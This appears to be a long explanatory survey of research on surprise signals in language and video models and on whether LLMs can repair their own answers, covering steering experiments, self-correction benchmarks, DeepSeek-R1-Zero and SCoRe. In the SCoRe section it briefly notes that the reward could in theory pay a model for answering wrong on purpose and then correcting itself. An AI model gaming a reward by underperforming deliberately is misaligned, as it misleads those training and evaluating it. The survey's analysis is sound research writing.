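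To test whether this record has any effect, the researchers steered the model by adding numbers to its activations while it processed an unchanged text. Pushing the activations towards the average for unexpected tokens raised the entropy of the next prediction, meaning that the model became less certain about what would come next. Pushing them towards the average for expected tokens lowered the entropy. The researchers also steered along another curve, which tracked the entropy of the model's coming prediction. This curve was just as easy to find, but steering along its whole range of 0.93 nats moved the actual entropy by only 0.04 nats in a chat. A network can therefore contain information that it makes little use of, which is a reason for caution about the error-tracking neurons in Qwen.

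The effect also occurs without steering. Asvin G. and Lindsey took a fixed text, added one token to it, and measured how the entropy of the following prediction changed. They repeated this with tokens from likely to unlikely. If *H* is the entropy before the token, *S* its surprisal and Δ*H* the change in entropy, the results roughly followed a straight line:

Δ*H*/*H* ≈ *a*(*S* − *H*)/*H* + β.

In a made-up example, *H* = 1 nat, *S* = 3 nats and *a* = 0.1. The token is more surprising than expected by 2 nats, twice the entropy, so with β = 0 the entropy rises by 20%, to 1.2 nats. If *S* had also been 1 nat, the entropy would have stayed the same. The sensitivity *a* was similar in the assistant version of Llama and the base model (the model before post-training), so the reaction to surprise seems to come from pretraining.

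Post-training changed β. For the assistant in its chat format, β was strongly negative, so entropy fell even after a token that was exactly as surprising as expected. This may partly be because the researchers measured β at the start of an answer, where the first word limits much of what can follow. But other comparisons also suggest that post-training makes a model's predictions more certain on text it wrote. On its own chat text, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct had a median entropy of 0.02 nats, roughly equivalent to giving one token a probability of 99.7%. On web text, the median was 1.74 nats, equivalent to an even choice among nearly six tokens.

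Those two figures overstate the effect of authorship, because the web text also differed in subject and style and lacked the chat format. In a fairer comparison, five assistant models answered the same 20 questions, and each then read all the answers in the same format. Every model had lower entropy on its own answers than on those of any other model. The difference was between 0.1 and 0.4 nats for the largest models and roughly zero for models with around 2 billion weights. The base version of Llama did not show this lower entropy on the assistant's answers.

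The developers of OLMo-3, an open model with 32 billion weights, released a copy from each stage of its training, which let Asvin G. and Lindsey see when the effect appears. The base model didn't show it. After training on example answers, the model was more certain about its own text, but only when that text was in the assistant's part of the chat. Training on pairs of better and worse answers extended the effect to other formats, and reinforcement learning strengthened it. Its early appearance is strange because the model didn't write the example answers. Asvin G. and Lindsey tentatively suggest a feedback loop in which post-training makes the model more confident in assistant text, its own text then usually has low surprise, and the mechanism from pretraining turns that low surprise into still more confidence.

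An assistant also seems to form expectations about what it will say. When the researchers asked 50 times for any food, the assistant version of Llama kept picking the same few, while the base model's choices varied more. They then supplied the first words of the answer, a technique called prefilling, using words from the model's own answer to a more specific request. When the supplied words were "Haggis is", the assistant was less certain throughout the rest of its answer if it had been asked to think of a food than if it had been asked to describe haggis. The same was true for all eight subjects they tried. The base model showed the opposite pattern, which suggests that the vagueness of the request alone doesn't explain the assistant's uncertainty.

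When told in its instructions that someone else might have written its opening words, the model could often tell when they had. This judgment doesn't seem to come from the signal for unlikely tokens. After the model had written its answer, Asvin G. and Lindsey replaced its stored activations for the request "think of a food" with those for "describe haggis", and it mostly stopped reporting that its opening words had been prefilled. Applying only the part of this change that involved surprise and entropy made no difference, while applying the rest had the full effect. A model's statement that something was unexpected is therefore weak evidence about its internal surprise signal, and the presence of that signal is weak evidence that the model can report it.

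### How much of Sutton's claim survives

These experiments make it hard to deny that something in a language model registers a failed prediction. Llama tracks expectations in the strong sense, though modestly, when an unlikely token makes it less certain about the next one. It does so more fully in the game with Apple and Orange, where the surprising events were the game's responses to Llama's own moves, and Llama's choices improved as a result. That comes close to what Sutton said language models lack, and it supports Patel's view that they adjust in context.

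Sutton could fairly reply that these are small adjustments. Becoming less certain after an odd word is useful, but it doesn't make the model any better at predicting the next odd word. The model also loses whatever it learned about Apple and Orange once the text of the game is gone. The evidence comes from simple prompts and from models well behind the best of late 2026. Asvin G. and Lindsey note that they did not study agents, whose own words alternate with documents and program output, so it is unclear how the signal behaves when a tool returns something strange. The experiments also don't test for surprise in the philosopher Donald Davidson's richer sense, which requires beliefs about one's own beliefs.

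His complaint that models predict what people would say, rather than what will happen, also partly holds. A text game is a very small world, and most of the unexpected tokens in these experiments were words that somebody might have written. Models that learn from video are a better test because they predict what happens next in a scene.

### Impossible events on video

Infants can't say what they expect, so psychologists show them a possible event and an impossible one, such as a ball that stops at a wall and a ball that passes through it. If infants look longer at the impossible event, the psychologists infer that it violated an expectation. For video models, researchers measure prediction error instead of looking time. The model receives the start of a clip and predicts a numerical summary of the later frames, and the error is the distance between this prediction and the summary of the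 actual frames. Researchers calculate the error outside the model, so a large error can reveal a failed expectation but not a reaction to it.

Several groups have interpreted such prediction errors as physical surprise. Quentin Garrido and colleagues, for example, argued in 2025 that an understanding of intuitive physics emerges when a model trains on natural videos. In the November 2026 preprint *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev examined what else can raise or lower the error.

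Part of the evidence is favourable. The experimenters tested three models that predict the next video frames from both the video and an action, such as a push on a block. They kept the outcome on screen the same but told the model that the opposite action had caused it. Prediction error rose in all three models, about thirtyfold for LeWorldModel in one version of the test but only about 1% for the other two models. These models do predict how the world will respond to an action, which is what Sutton asked for.

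But changing only the colour also raised the error, even though every object was in the same place. In the two models that reacted only slightly to a wrong action, the colour change added about 16 and 6 times as much error as the wrong action did. This could still be a reasonable reaction, since objects rarely change colour in an instant and an infant might stare too. Hristov and colleagues therefore also changed the colour of whole clips from beginning to end, so that nothing odd happened at any point. In V-JEPA2-L, a different video model, this slightly lowered the error compared with the original clips, whereas a measure of physical surprise should have stayed the same. Replacing a clip with a single repeated frame, which removes all movement, tended to raise the error.

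In the most informative experiment, a simulated ball falls toward either a solid platform or an opening, then either stops at that height or keeps falling. Each movement is possible in only one of the two settings. Hristov and colleagues made 256 versions of the scene and measured the errors of V-JEPA2-G, a larger model in the same family.

| | Ball stops | Ball keeps falling |
|---|---|---|
| Solid platform | Possible, higher error | Impossible, lower error |
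| Opening | Impossible, higher error | Possible, lower error |

The model's error was higher whenever the ball stopped, whether or not there was anything to stop it. An experimenter who had used only the opening would have concluded that the model knows that unsupported things fall. Testing it on the platform as well showed that its correct responses over the opening had little to do with whether the event was possible. The researchers chose a cut-off on separate clips and called every clip with an error above it impossible. They were right 80.7% of the time over the opening and 27.1% of the time on the platform. The average, 53.9%, is barely better than guessing, and the cut-off wrongly flagged about 69% of the possible events.

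V-JEPA2-G may still encode some information about physics. Hristov and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to separate possible from impossible events using the model's internal representations of a standard set of test videos. It was right 57.9% of the time on scenes it hadn't seen, where guessing would give 50%. The same test on a model that learns by filling in missing pixels gave 49.2%. So V-JEPA2-G seems to represent a little about which events are possible, but its prediction error doesn't reliably reflect this. The falling-ball test covers one kind of simulated scene with few colours and camera positions, and the error may track physics better elsewhere. Anyone who wants to use the error to detect impossible events would first have to check that it does, in settings where the same movement is sometimes possible and sometimes not.

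## Whether a model can repair an answer it has already given

A signal for unexpected words does little to help a model find its own mistakes. The model usually wrote the wrong word because it gave that word a high probability, so the word is not unexpected when the model reads it back. The model has to find the mistake another way, such as by working through the problem again or testing the answer against the question.

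Suppose a model has to count the pencils in 12 boxes of 8, plus 15 loose ones, and writes that 12 × 8 is 95 and the total is 110. To repair this answer, it has to detect that something is wrong, locate the faulty multiplication, and correct the product to 96 and the total to 111. A model can do one of these without the others. The boxes hold an even number of pencils, so adding 15 must give an odd total. A model that notices this can tell that 110 is wrong without knowing which step failed. A model that solves the problem again from scratch may also reach 111 without noticing that its first answer was wrong.

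### What a second look costs

Reviewing an answer can also spoil it. Let *A* be the share of answers that are right before the review, *h* the share of those right answers that the review spoils, and *r* the share of wrong answers that it repairs. Accuracy after the review is then

*A*(1 − *h*) + (1 − *A*)*r*.

Suppose a model that reviews its answers corrects 20% of the wrong ones (*r* = 0.2) and spoils 5% of the right ones (*h* = 0.05). If it starts at 50% accuracy, it loses 2.5 points and gains 10, rising to 57.5%. At 80% it loses 4 points and gains 4, so its accuracy doesn't change. At 90% it falls to 87.5%. The break-even accuracy is *r*/(*r* + *h*). Above that point, reviewing lowers accuracy even though the model corrects wrong answers at four times the rate it spoils right ones.

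In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Zhang (2026) measured how often 29 open models repaired their wrong answers and how often they spoiled their right ones. Llama-3.1-70B, answering yes-or-no questions about a passage (the BoolQ test), repaired 35% of its wrong answers and spoiled 5.4% of its right ones. The smaller Llama-3.1-8B, answering school maths problems (the GSM8K test), also repaired 35% but spoiled 19.1%. The larger model's accuracy still fell by 1.1 points while the smaller one's rose by 25.5, because the larger model started at 89% accuracy and the smaller one at 17%.

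That 17% is suspicious because Tie, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?*, measured about 82% for the same small model on a sample of the same maths problems. Some of Zhang's runs had tight limits on answer length, so the review may largely have repaired errors that those limits caused. Over the whole study, review lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models on BoolQ, 10 of 28 on GSM8K, and 9 of 26 on a test of causal reasoning.

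The wording of the request also affects accuracy. Zhang gave 11 models their own BoolQ answers with five different instructions, some encouraging them to keep the answer and some to change it. All five lowered average accuracy, but a neutral request to double-check lowered it the least. Stronger encouragement to change an answer led to more additional errors than additional corrections.

### Why the early results looked better

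Early reports of self-correction were often favourable. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) traced some of that success to the use of an answer key. In two well-known methods, software compared each answer with the correct one and prompted the model to revise only when they differed. Correct answers were never revised, so *h* was zero and the score couldn't fall.

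With the answer key, GPT-3.5 rose from 75.8% to 89.7% on CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. Random guessing on the questions it first got wrong would have raised its score almost as much, to 87.9%. Each question has five options, so two different guesses from the remaining four would include the right answer half the time.

Huang and colleagues then tested what they called intrinsic self-correction, in which the models decided whether to keep their answers without access to the answer key. After one round of review, GPT-3.5's accuracy on CommonSenseQA fell from 75.8% to 38.1%. The wrong options in this test often look relevant, and Huang and colleagues suspect that the request for a review pushed the model towards them. GPT-4's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and to 89.0% after two. GPT-4 was tested on 200 questions, so the first drop amounts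 to eight fewer correct answers. Other wordings of the request lowered the newer GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy less, and the best of them reduced its maths score by only half a percentage point, but none raised it.

Some of the other early gains came from poor initial instructions. In one task, the model had to write a text that included a given set of words, and review had raised the score from 44.0 to 67.0. But the review prompt explained the task better than the original prompt. When Huang and colleagues put clear instructions in the original prompt, the model scored 81.8 on its first try, and review then lowered the score to 75.1.

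Reviewing an answer also uses computation that could instead generate more independent answers. Huang and colleagues had several copies of GPT-3.5 criticize one another's maths answers. This method scored 83.0% with nine answers per problem, while taking the most common of nine independent answers scored 88.2%.

Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, turned these objections into a standard for the field. A fair test of self-correction has to start from the best answer the system could have given with the same information and effort. By this standard, their survey found no convincing case of a model repairing its answers in general tasks just because someone asked it to. Self-correction does work in three situations. The first is when checking is much easier than answering, as with a list of politicians born in New York, where the model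 can check one name at a time. The others are when the model has reliable outside feedback, such as the result of running a program, and when it has had extensive training in giving feedback, often with more than 100,000 examples. Models could usually fix an error once they had good feedback, so Kamoi and colleagues concluded that producing the feedback was the bottleneck.

### Do stronger models make deeper mistakes?

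If feedback is the bottleneck, the models best at detecting their errors should repair the most. Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, tested this by giving three models 500 of the harder GSM8K problems and collecting their 346 wrong answers. Li used one prompt to have each model judge whether the solution was correct, and another to have it check the solution and fix any errors.

| Model | Right at first | Wrong answers | Flagged as wrong | Repaired |
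|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 94.0% | 30 | 17 (57%) | 5 (17%) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66.4% | 168 | 137 (82%) | 45 (27%) |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 70.4% | 148 | 15 (10%) | 43 (29%) |

Claude 3 Haiku flagged only 15 of its errors but repaired 43, so it repaired at least 28 answers that it had not flagged. It probably just solved those problems again. The models judged only wrong answers, so a model that called every solution wrong would have scored 100%, which makes GPT-3.5's high detection rate less impressive.

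Li also asked each model to locate the error, then gave it that location as a hint. With the hint, GPT-3.5 repaired 26 errors instead of 45 and Claude repaired 19 instead of 43, perhaps because they had pointed to the wrong step. DeepSeek repaired eight errors with the hint and five without it, although Li writes that hints hurt all three models.

The strongest model repaired the smallest share of its errors, which Li calls the accuracy-correction paradox. The proposed explanation is that stronger models make fewer but deeper errors, such as misreading the problem, while weaker models make arithmetic slips that a second look will catch. This is plausible, because a problem that a model with 94% accuracy gets wrong is probably hard, and a second attempt at a hard problem is less likely to succeed than a second attempt at an easy one.

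The evidence for it is thin, however. The other two models together repaired 28% of their errors. At that rate DeepSeek would have repaired about eight of its 30 errors instead of five, and chance alone would produce five or fewer about one time in eight. The models also classified their own errors, and Li's results give little reason to trust them to do so. DeepSeek's errors were reported as 44% misreadings, 33% faulty logic and 22% arithmetic. No whole number of errors out of 30 gives 22%, although two out of nine does. The three models also come from different companies and differ in much more than their accuracy.

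The paradox hardly matters in practice. DeepSeek's five repairs would raise its accuracy by one percentage point, and a review that also changed five of its 470 right answers to wrong ones would cancel that gain. Li's experiment can't show whether a review would introduce that many errors, because the models reviewed only wrong answers.

### Where review helps now

Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, tested newer models on tasks whose answers vary in how easy they are to check. The easiest to check was satisfiability (SAT), in which the model must set each variable to true or false so that every condition on a list holds. Their example has 19 variables, which allow more than half a million combinations, but checking one combination takes only 40 short steps. They also used BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a collection of difficult puzzles and judgement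 questions, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the following rates in their tests.

| Task | Right at first | Right answers spoiled | Wrong answers repaired | Right after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT | 75.6% | 0% | 74% | 93.6% |
| Extra Hard, open answers | 28.8% | 24% | 14% | 31.9% |
| Extra Hard, multiple choice | 35.0% | 38% | 20% | 34.5% |
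| Humanity's Last Exam | 11.0% | 77% | 12% | 13.5% |

On SAT, the model corrected most of its wrong answers and kept all its right ones. On Humanity's Last Exam, its score also rose, from 22 to 27 out of 200, but it changed 17 of its 22 right answers to wrong ones and 22 wrong answers to right ones. That is closer to guessing twice than to repairing errors, and a gain of five answers is too small to rule out chance.

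These results don't fit Li's paradox very well. On SAT, the weakest model, Mistral Large, repaired about half of its errors, while the strongest, Gemini 3 Pro, repaired all of the few it made. Gemini was again the strongest on the open-answer puzzles, but it repaired only 9% of its errors, the smallest share of any model. The difficulty of checking the remaining errors seems to matter at least as much as how good the model is.

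Some of these gains are hard to interpret by the standard of Kamoi and colleagues. On the Extra Hard puzzles, the first prompt asked for just a short answer, while the revision prompt let the model think step by step, so some of the improvement may come from the chance to reason rather than from reviewing the first answer. Stav and colleagues found larger gains on the kinds of puzzle that two other language models rated as needing more reasoning or as having answers that are easier to check. Review raised scores by 16 points on logic grid puzzles and lowered them by 4 on movie recommendations. A first chance to reason could explain the larger gains on puzzles that need more reasoning, but it less easily explains those on puzzles with answers that are easier to check. Even on SAT, only the review prompt told the models to go through the conditions one by one.

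In their 2025 benchmark, Tie and colleagues tested outside help more directly by running Reflexion, in which a model writes comments on its failed attempt and tries again, with and without external tools. Averaged over several models, Reflexion lowered accuracy on HotpotQA, a test of factual questions, by 11 points without tools and raised it by 7 with them. On GSM8K, accuracy fell by 19 points without tools and rose by 3 with them.

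Methods without tools sometimes worked as well. In chain-of-verification, a model writes questions that would expose errors in its answer, answers them, and revises. This raised the average on GSM8K, a set of maths problems, from 86.5% to 92.2%. Asking for step-by-step reasoning in a single pass gave 92.0%, so the review added almost nothing. But on AQUA, another set of maths problems, chain-of-verification raised the score by 10 points, while step-by-step reasoning lowered it by one. The largest gains came on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, but they are the least trustworthy because the models averaged only 18.6% before review. Guessing among the four options would give 25%, so something other than a lack of knowledge must have lowered their first scores.

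Tie and colleagues measured the two rates directly for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on three of the harder tests. Chain-of-verification repaired 40.8% of wrong answers and spoiled 7.5% of right ones, so it raises accuracy only if the model starts below about 84%. These rates are much better than those Huang and colleagues found in 2023, but a model that is usually right still has little to gain. Reasoning models, which already check their work before they answer, gained little from an added review.

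### The same error from a user

In all of these experiments, someone asks the model to check its answer. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) tested whether a model will correct an error without being asked. The wrong answer appears either in the user's message, along with the question, or in the model's own reply, which software prefills and the model then continues. When a user claimed that 1 + 1 is 3, a model replied that the answer is 2, but when the same claim was prefilled in its own reply, it ended the reply without correcting it.

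The gap between the two versions is what Tsui calls the self-correction blind spot, defined as

1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message).

If a model reaches the right answer 80% of the time when the error comes from the user and 20% of the time when the error seems to be the model's own, its blind spot is 75%. Across 14 open models without reasoning training, the blind spot averaged 64.5%. The errors ranged from trivial ones like the sum above to faulty steps in long mathematical solutions. The blind spot was 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4, the two closed models with reported figures.

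A lack of knowledge can't explain this gap, because the same model corrects the same error when it comes from someone else. Tsui then added "Wait" after the error in the model's reply and let the model continue, which reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. "But" and "However" also helped, though less. None of these words identifies or locates the error, but they make the text more likely to continue with a second thought, which is what usually follows them.

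Tsui looked for the origin of the habit in post-training examples, counting words such as "Wait", "Hold on" and "Hmm". In ordinary collections of model answers, the typical example contained none. People write or approve most of these answers with the mistakes already removed. In two large collections written by reasoning models, the typical example had 30 such words in one and 170 in the other. Reasoning models had almost no blind spot, and when Tsui trained Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples from one of these collections, its blind spot shrank by 76%.

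It is less certain that the models treat an error differently because it is their own. The model begins a new reply when the error is in the user's message, but when the error is in its own reply, it is continuing a text that already looks complete and will most likely stop. Tsui averaged the difference in activations between the two versions and found that shifting the activations of Llama and Qwen models towards the user version made them correct more errors. But that difference reflects both whose error it is and where it appears, and Tsui says the design can't separate the two. Adding "Wait" hardly moved the activations in this direction, so it must work mostly through another mechanism.

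### A habit or a missing skill

The evidence strongly suggests that the models failed to correct the errors Tsui inserted out of habit. They had the knowledge to correct them, and a single word was often enough to make them use it. The model also became much better at correcting mathematical errors after training on 5,306 examples, more than 98% of which had nothing to do with mathematics. It is very unlikely to have learned the mathematics from those examples, so it probably learned to go back over what it had written.

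Inserted errors are often easier for a model to recognize than its own mistakes, because many are errors it would never have made. Tsui also collected errors that models had really made and left uncorrected, and presented them as though a user had written them. The models caught only between 4.3% and 10.8% of these. They had the knowledge to catch that fraction but had not used it. For the rest, changing the apparent author made no difference. The models may have lacked the knowledge to see those errors, or something other than authorship may have kept them from using it. The 64.5% figure therefore describes a gap under controlled conditions, and is little guide to how many everyday mistakes a model could repair with the knowledge it already has.

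The habit also has a drawback that these tests don't measure, because every answer in them was wrong. Adding "Wait" to a right answer encourages the model to abandon it, as Zhang's more forceful instructions did. Tsui's remedies make a model more likely to reconsider, which should raise *r*. But to keep *h* low, the model must recognize when an answer is already right, an ability that Huang and colleagues found missing in 2023.

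## Correcting course while reasoning and acting

Tsui taught Llama to recheck its work by training it on text from reasoning models. At least one reasoning model learned to do this without such examples. The company DeepSeek reported in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) that DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which it made by training a base model with reinforcement learning alone, began to check its steps and try other approaches.

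### Reward for the right answer

DeepSeek prompted the model to reason before answering but didn't mention checking. The model received reward when a simple checker found its final answer or code correct, and for putting its reasoning and answer in the required places. The content of its reasoning didn't affect the reward.

Checking could still spread, because the training procedure compares several solutions to the same question. The model wrote 16 solutions to each, and the procedure gave every solution a score,

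*A* = (*r* − mean) / standard deviation,

where *r* is the solution's reward, and the mean and standard deviation are those of all 16 rewards. Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and 4 of the 16 are right. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right solution scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The procedure then makes every token in the right solutions a little more probable, including any "wait" along the way, and every token in the wrong ones a little less probable.

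Suppose that eight of the solutions include a check and three of these are right, compared with only one of the eight without a check. The scores of the solutions with a check add up to +2.3 and those of the others to −2.3, so the update makes checking more common. This can happen without anyone describing a check, as long as the model sometimes produces one and is right more often when it does.

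However, this training also reinforces anything that accompanies right answers, whether or not it helps produce them. If the model tends to write "wait" in solutions that would have succeeded anyway, training will make "wait" more common too, so a model that checks more after training hasn't necessarily become better at finding its errors.

Training raised the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek also counted occurrences of ten words that suggest reflection, such as "mistake", "verify" and "wait", and found five to seven times as many at the end of training as at the start. Solutions grew much longer over the same period, which alone would raise the count.

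The word "wait" was almost absent early in training, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more frequent after step 8,000. DeepSeek calls this sudden increase an "aha moment". But at step 8,200, the engineers doubled the maximum solution length, and both length and accuracy jumped. The higher limit may explain part of the increase in "wait".

DeepSeek's example of an aha moment is a model's attempt to solve the equation √(*a* − √(*a* + *x*)) = *x*. The model squares both sides twice, gets a fourth-degree equation, and then writes "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." It starts over, but it again begins by squaring both sides. The published extract ends soon afterwards, so it shows the model reconsidering but not finding an error.

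Reward can only make a phrase more common if the model already produces it sometimes. A five- to sevenfold increase implies that the base model used some of the ten words before any reward, though the list includes ordinary words such as "but" and "check". Tsui's experiment also suggests that the ability to correct errors precedes reasoning training, because models without such training often corrected an error once "Wait" followed it. The reward probably made an occasional behavior regular. DeepSeek-R1, which the company released for general use, is a less clear case than R1-Zero because its training began with thousands of examples of conversational reasoning.

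### Why it matters where the mistake is

A second attempt in the same chain of thought can be much more likely to succeed than a fresh start, but only if the model learns where the first attempt went wrong. Suppose a solution takes 20 steps and the model gets each step right 80% of the time, so it gets the whole solution right about 1% of the time. Learning that the third step was wrong rules out every solution that begins with those three steps, whereas learning only that the complete solution was wrong rules out just one of many wrong solutions.

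Wolf, Wies and Shashua (2026) turned this into a theorem in *When Does In-Context Search Help?*. In their mathematical model, if a reasoner locates its earliest mistake often enough, the number of attempts it needs grows only polynomially with the length of the solution, while the number of independent attempts needed can grow exponentially. A reasoner that finds mistakes only in the second half of a 20-step solution can fail a thousand times without becoming more likely to get the first step right. Approving steps is also risky, because approving a wrong step makes the model more likely to repeat it. Wolf and colleagues also analysed a simplified form of reinforcement learning with checkable answers, and found that the best policy makes a step less likely once the model has identified it as a mistake. This suggests why training like DeepSeek's might produce real search, but it assumes that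 the model can find the mistakes.

### Training the second attempt directly

A more direct approach is to reward the act of correction. *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024), from Google DeepMind, does this with a method called SCoRe. The model answers a problem, reads a message saying there might be an error, and answers again. The message is the same whether or not the first answer was right.

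Simpler methods failed. When the researchers trained the model to imitate successful repairs, it got better at correcting the mistakes in a fixed collection but worse at correcting its own, which changed as it learned. When they used ordinary reinforcement learning and rewarded the second answer, the model learned to give its best answer first and then leave it unchanged. This earns as much reward on the training problems as correcting a mistake does, so the training did not favour correction.

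SCoRe therefore has two stages. In the first stage, training rewards the model for a right second answer and penalizes it if its first answers drift from those of the original model. The penalty preserves some mistakes for the model to correct. In the second stage, both answers earn reward, and the second also earns a bonus of α(*r*₂ − *r*₁), where *r*₁ and *r*₂ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back* (2026), which reimplemented SCoRe for comparison with another method, set α to 10. With that setting, the second answer earns the following rewards, not counting a small penalty for drifting from the original model.

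| First answer | Second answer | Reward for the second answer |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 1 + 10 = 11 |
| Right | Right | 1 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 |
| Right | Wrong | 0 − 10 = −10 |

In theory, a model could receive more reward by deliberately answering wrong at first and then correcting itself than by being right twice. Kumar and colleagues' model doesn't seem to have learned to do this, since its first answers improved. On 500 problems from MATH, a set of competition problems, the original Gemini 1.5 Flash got 52.6% right at first and 41.4% after review. With SCoRe, it got 60.0% right at first and 64.4% after review.

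Most of this improvement came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones. The original model did this on 15.8% of the problems, and the trained model on 1.4%. The share of problems on which review corrected a wrong answer rose only from 4.6% to 5.8%. That gain was larger in programming, where a Gemini 1.0 Pro model trained with SCoRe corrected wrong answers on 15.2% of the problems in the HumanEval test, compared with 7.9% before training.

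Kumar and colleagues also compared revising solutions with generating more of them. With 32 solutions per maths problem, taking the most common answer raised accuracy by 7.4 points. Generating 16 solutions and having the model revise each one raised it by 10.5 points. Revisions therefore improved accuracy more than the same number of fresh solutions. In 2023, mutual criticism with GPT-3.5 had not outperformed fresh solutions in such a comparison. Training still required an answer key, but the model did not need one afterwards.

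### What happens after a first answer

Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 check their work in one long chain of thought, where it is harder to separate an answer from its review. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) used a language model to find every line that states a possible final answer, and counted everything after the first such line as reflection. People who checked 426 of these lines agreed with the model on 94% of them. The study covered eight reasoning models with between 7 and 685 billion weights, and 3,427 solutions from each to problems in five maths tests.

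Over 90% of the reflections either kept the previous answer or replaced a right answer with another right one. Reflections that corrected a wrong answer usually made up less than 2%. Reflection used 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens, depending on the model, and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. The models reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones.

The 90% figure is less bad than it sounds, because a model that is usually right should mostly confirm its first answers. The share of wrong first answers that reflection repairs is more revealing. Kang and colleagues didn't set out to measure this, but they tested software that stops a model as soon as it has stated an answer. Qwen3-8B scored 80.9% when stopped early and 84.7% when it ran to the end. Reflection therefore repaired about a fifth of the wrong answers, after subtracting any right ones it spoiled. This gain is modest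 but useful, and stopping early saved about 30% of the tokens.

Kang and colleagues also examined what models learn from text with a lot of reflection. They took solutions in which the right answer appeared more than six times, cut them off after each of the first six appearances, and trained two small models on equal amounts of each kind. The models trained on the longest solutions scored 4.05 points higher than those trained on the shortest, and 3.75 of those points came from better first answers. Including more examples of successful correction didn't make the models better at correcting themselves, much as Kumar and colleagues had found with imitation. Reinforcement learning also mainly improved first answers, by 4.6 and 7.7 points in the two models that Kang and colleagues compared before and after it, while the contribution of reflection grew by 0.3 points or less.

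Kang and colleagues' method can't show that the models learned to get things right straight away, because it misses corrections made before the first complete answer. If a model counting pencils writes that 12 × 8 is 95, changes it to 96, and then gives the correct total of 111, they would count a right first answer with no correction. On hard problems, the first complete answer comes late in the chain of thought, which leaves plenty of room for earlier corrections. Wolf and colleagues found signs of such corrections by having reasoning models continue from different points in unfinished solutions and measuring how often they succeeded. A passage of self-correction sometimes greatly raised the chance of success and sometimes lowered it.

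### Changes of strategy in the middle of a solution

Finding corrections that a model makes before its first answer requires looking at its whole chain of thought. In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026) collected over a million chains of thought. They trained models with 1.5 to 8 billion weights using the same reinforcement learning procedure as DeepSeek, and saved copies of each model during training. The tasks were maths problems, cryptic crossword clues and Rush Hour puzzles, in which the player slides cars around a crowded grid to free one of them. GPT-4o judged whether each solution contained a change of strategy marked by words such as "wait".

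About 6% of the solutions contained such a shift. In the smallest model, solutions with a shift were right 2.6% of the time, compared with 16.4% for the rest. Most of this gap comes from the mix of tasks, because over four fifths of the shifts occurred in Rush Hour, which the model almost never solved. In maths alone, the figures were 14.4% with a shift and 32.7% without. On crosswords, solutions with a shift did better (20.1% compared with 9.6%), but they were rare. Shifts didn't become more helpful as training went on.

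Some of the gap in maths exists because models change strategy more often on problems that are hard for them. When d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro compared attempts at the same problem, the gap shrank from 18 points to about 8. The remaining gap doesn't show that changing strategy does harm. A model has more reason to change strategy when an attempt is going badly, just as people who take painkillers tend to be in more pain than people who don't. Measuring the effect of a change would require knowing how the same attempt would have ended without it.

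After the smallest model had answered, the researchers then queried it again with an added cue to reconsider and think step by step. Its accuracy on 500 problems from MATH rose from 32.2% to 40.6%.

Luck alone can't explain this. If the second pass were only another attempt, it would be right as often as the first, and about as many answers would change from right to wrong as from wrong to right. This is nearly what happened with crosswords, where 5,380 answers improved and 5,004 got worse. In maths, 50,574 improved and 23,500 got worse. But the gain may not come from finding errors. The cue also asked for step-by-step reasoning, which often helps on its own, and the main comparison doesn't include a second pass with neutral wording. The second pass also made about 23% of the right answers wrong and corrected about 23% of the wrong ones. At those rates, a model that started with more than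 roughly 50% of its answers right would lose accuracy.

*Illusions of reflection* (Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis, 2025) describes an experiment in which eight models were asked to write new trick questions with a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1 more than the ball, and the reader must find the price of the ball. The tempting answer is 10 cents, but the correct answer is 5 cents. Three of the eight models also judged all the questions, and software prompted each model to reflect on the rejected ones and replace them. The share of valid questions rose from 23% to 44%, and repeated attempts explain nearly all of that gain.

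Only rejected questions got another attempt, so the score couldn't fall. If each replacement had only the same 23% chance of success as the original, the success rate would have risen to 41%. Reflection seems to have added very little beyond that. About 85% of the failed replacements broke the same rule as before, though that figure would be high anyway if most failures are of one kind. Weatherhead and colleagues also attribute the gains largely to chance.

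These results are weaker evidence about the best models of late 2026, because none of the studies covers a frontier model from that year. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro trained their models for at most 1,000 steps, and the smallest improved only from 31% to 35% in maths. DeepSeek-R1-Zero is hundreds of times larger, was trained for 10,400 steps, and began to write "wait" regularly only near the end. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro also checked DeepSeek-R1 and found few shifts, though their estimates of the rate range from zero to 5% depending on how shifts are counted. Kang and colleagues found mostly confirmation in a later version of DeepSeek-R1 too, so that pattern isn't limited to small models.

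### When a tool fails

An agent that uses tools doesn't have to find every error by thinking. If it tries to open a file that doesn't exist, the computer returns an error message. But sometimes a tool returns a wrong result that looks normal, and the agent has to notice that the result doesn't fit what it already knows.

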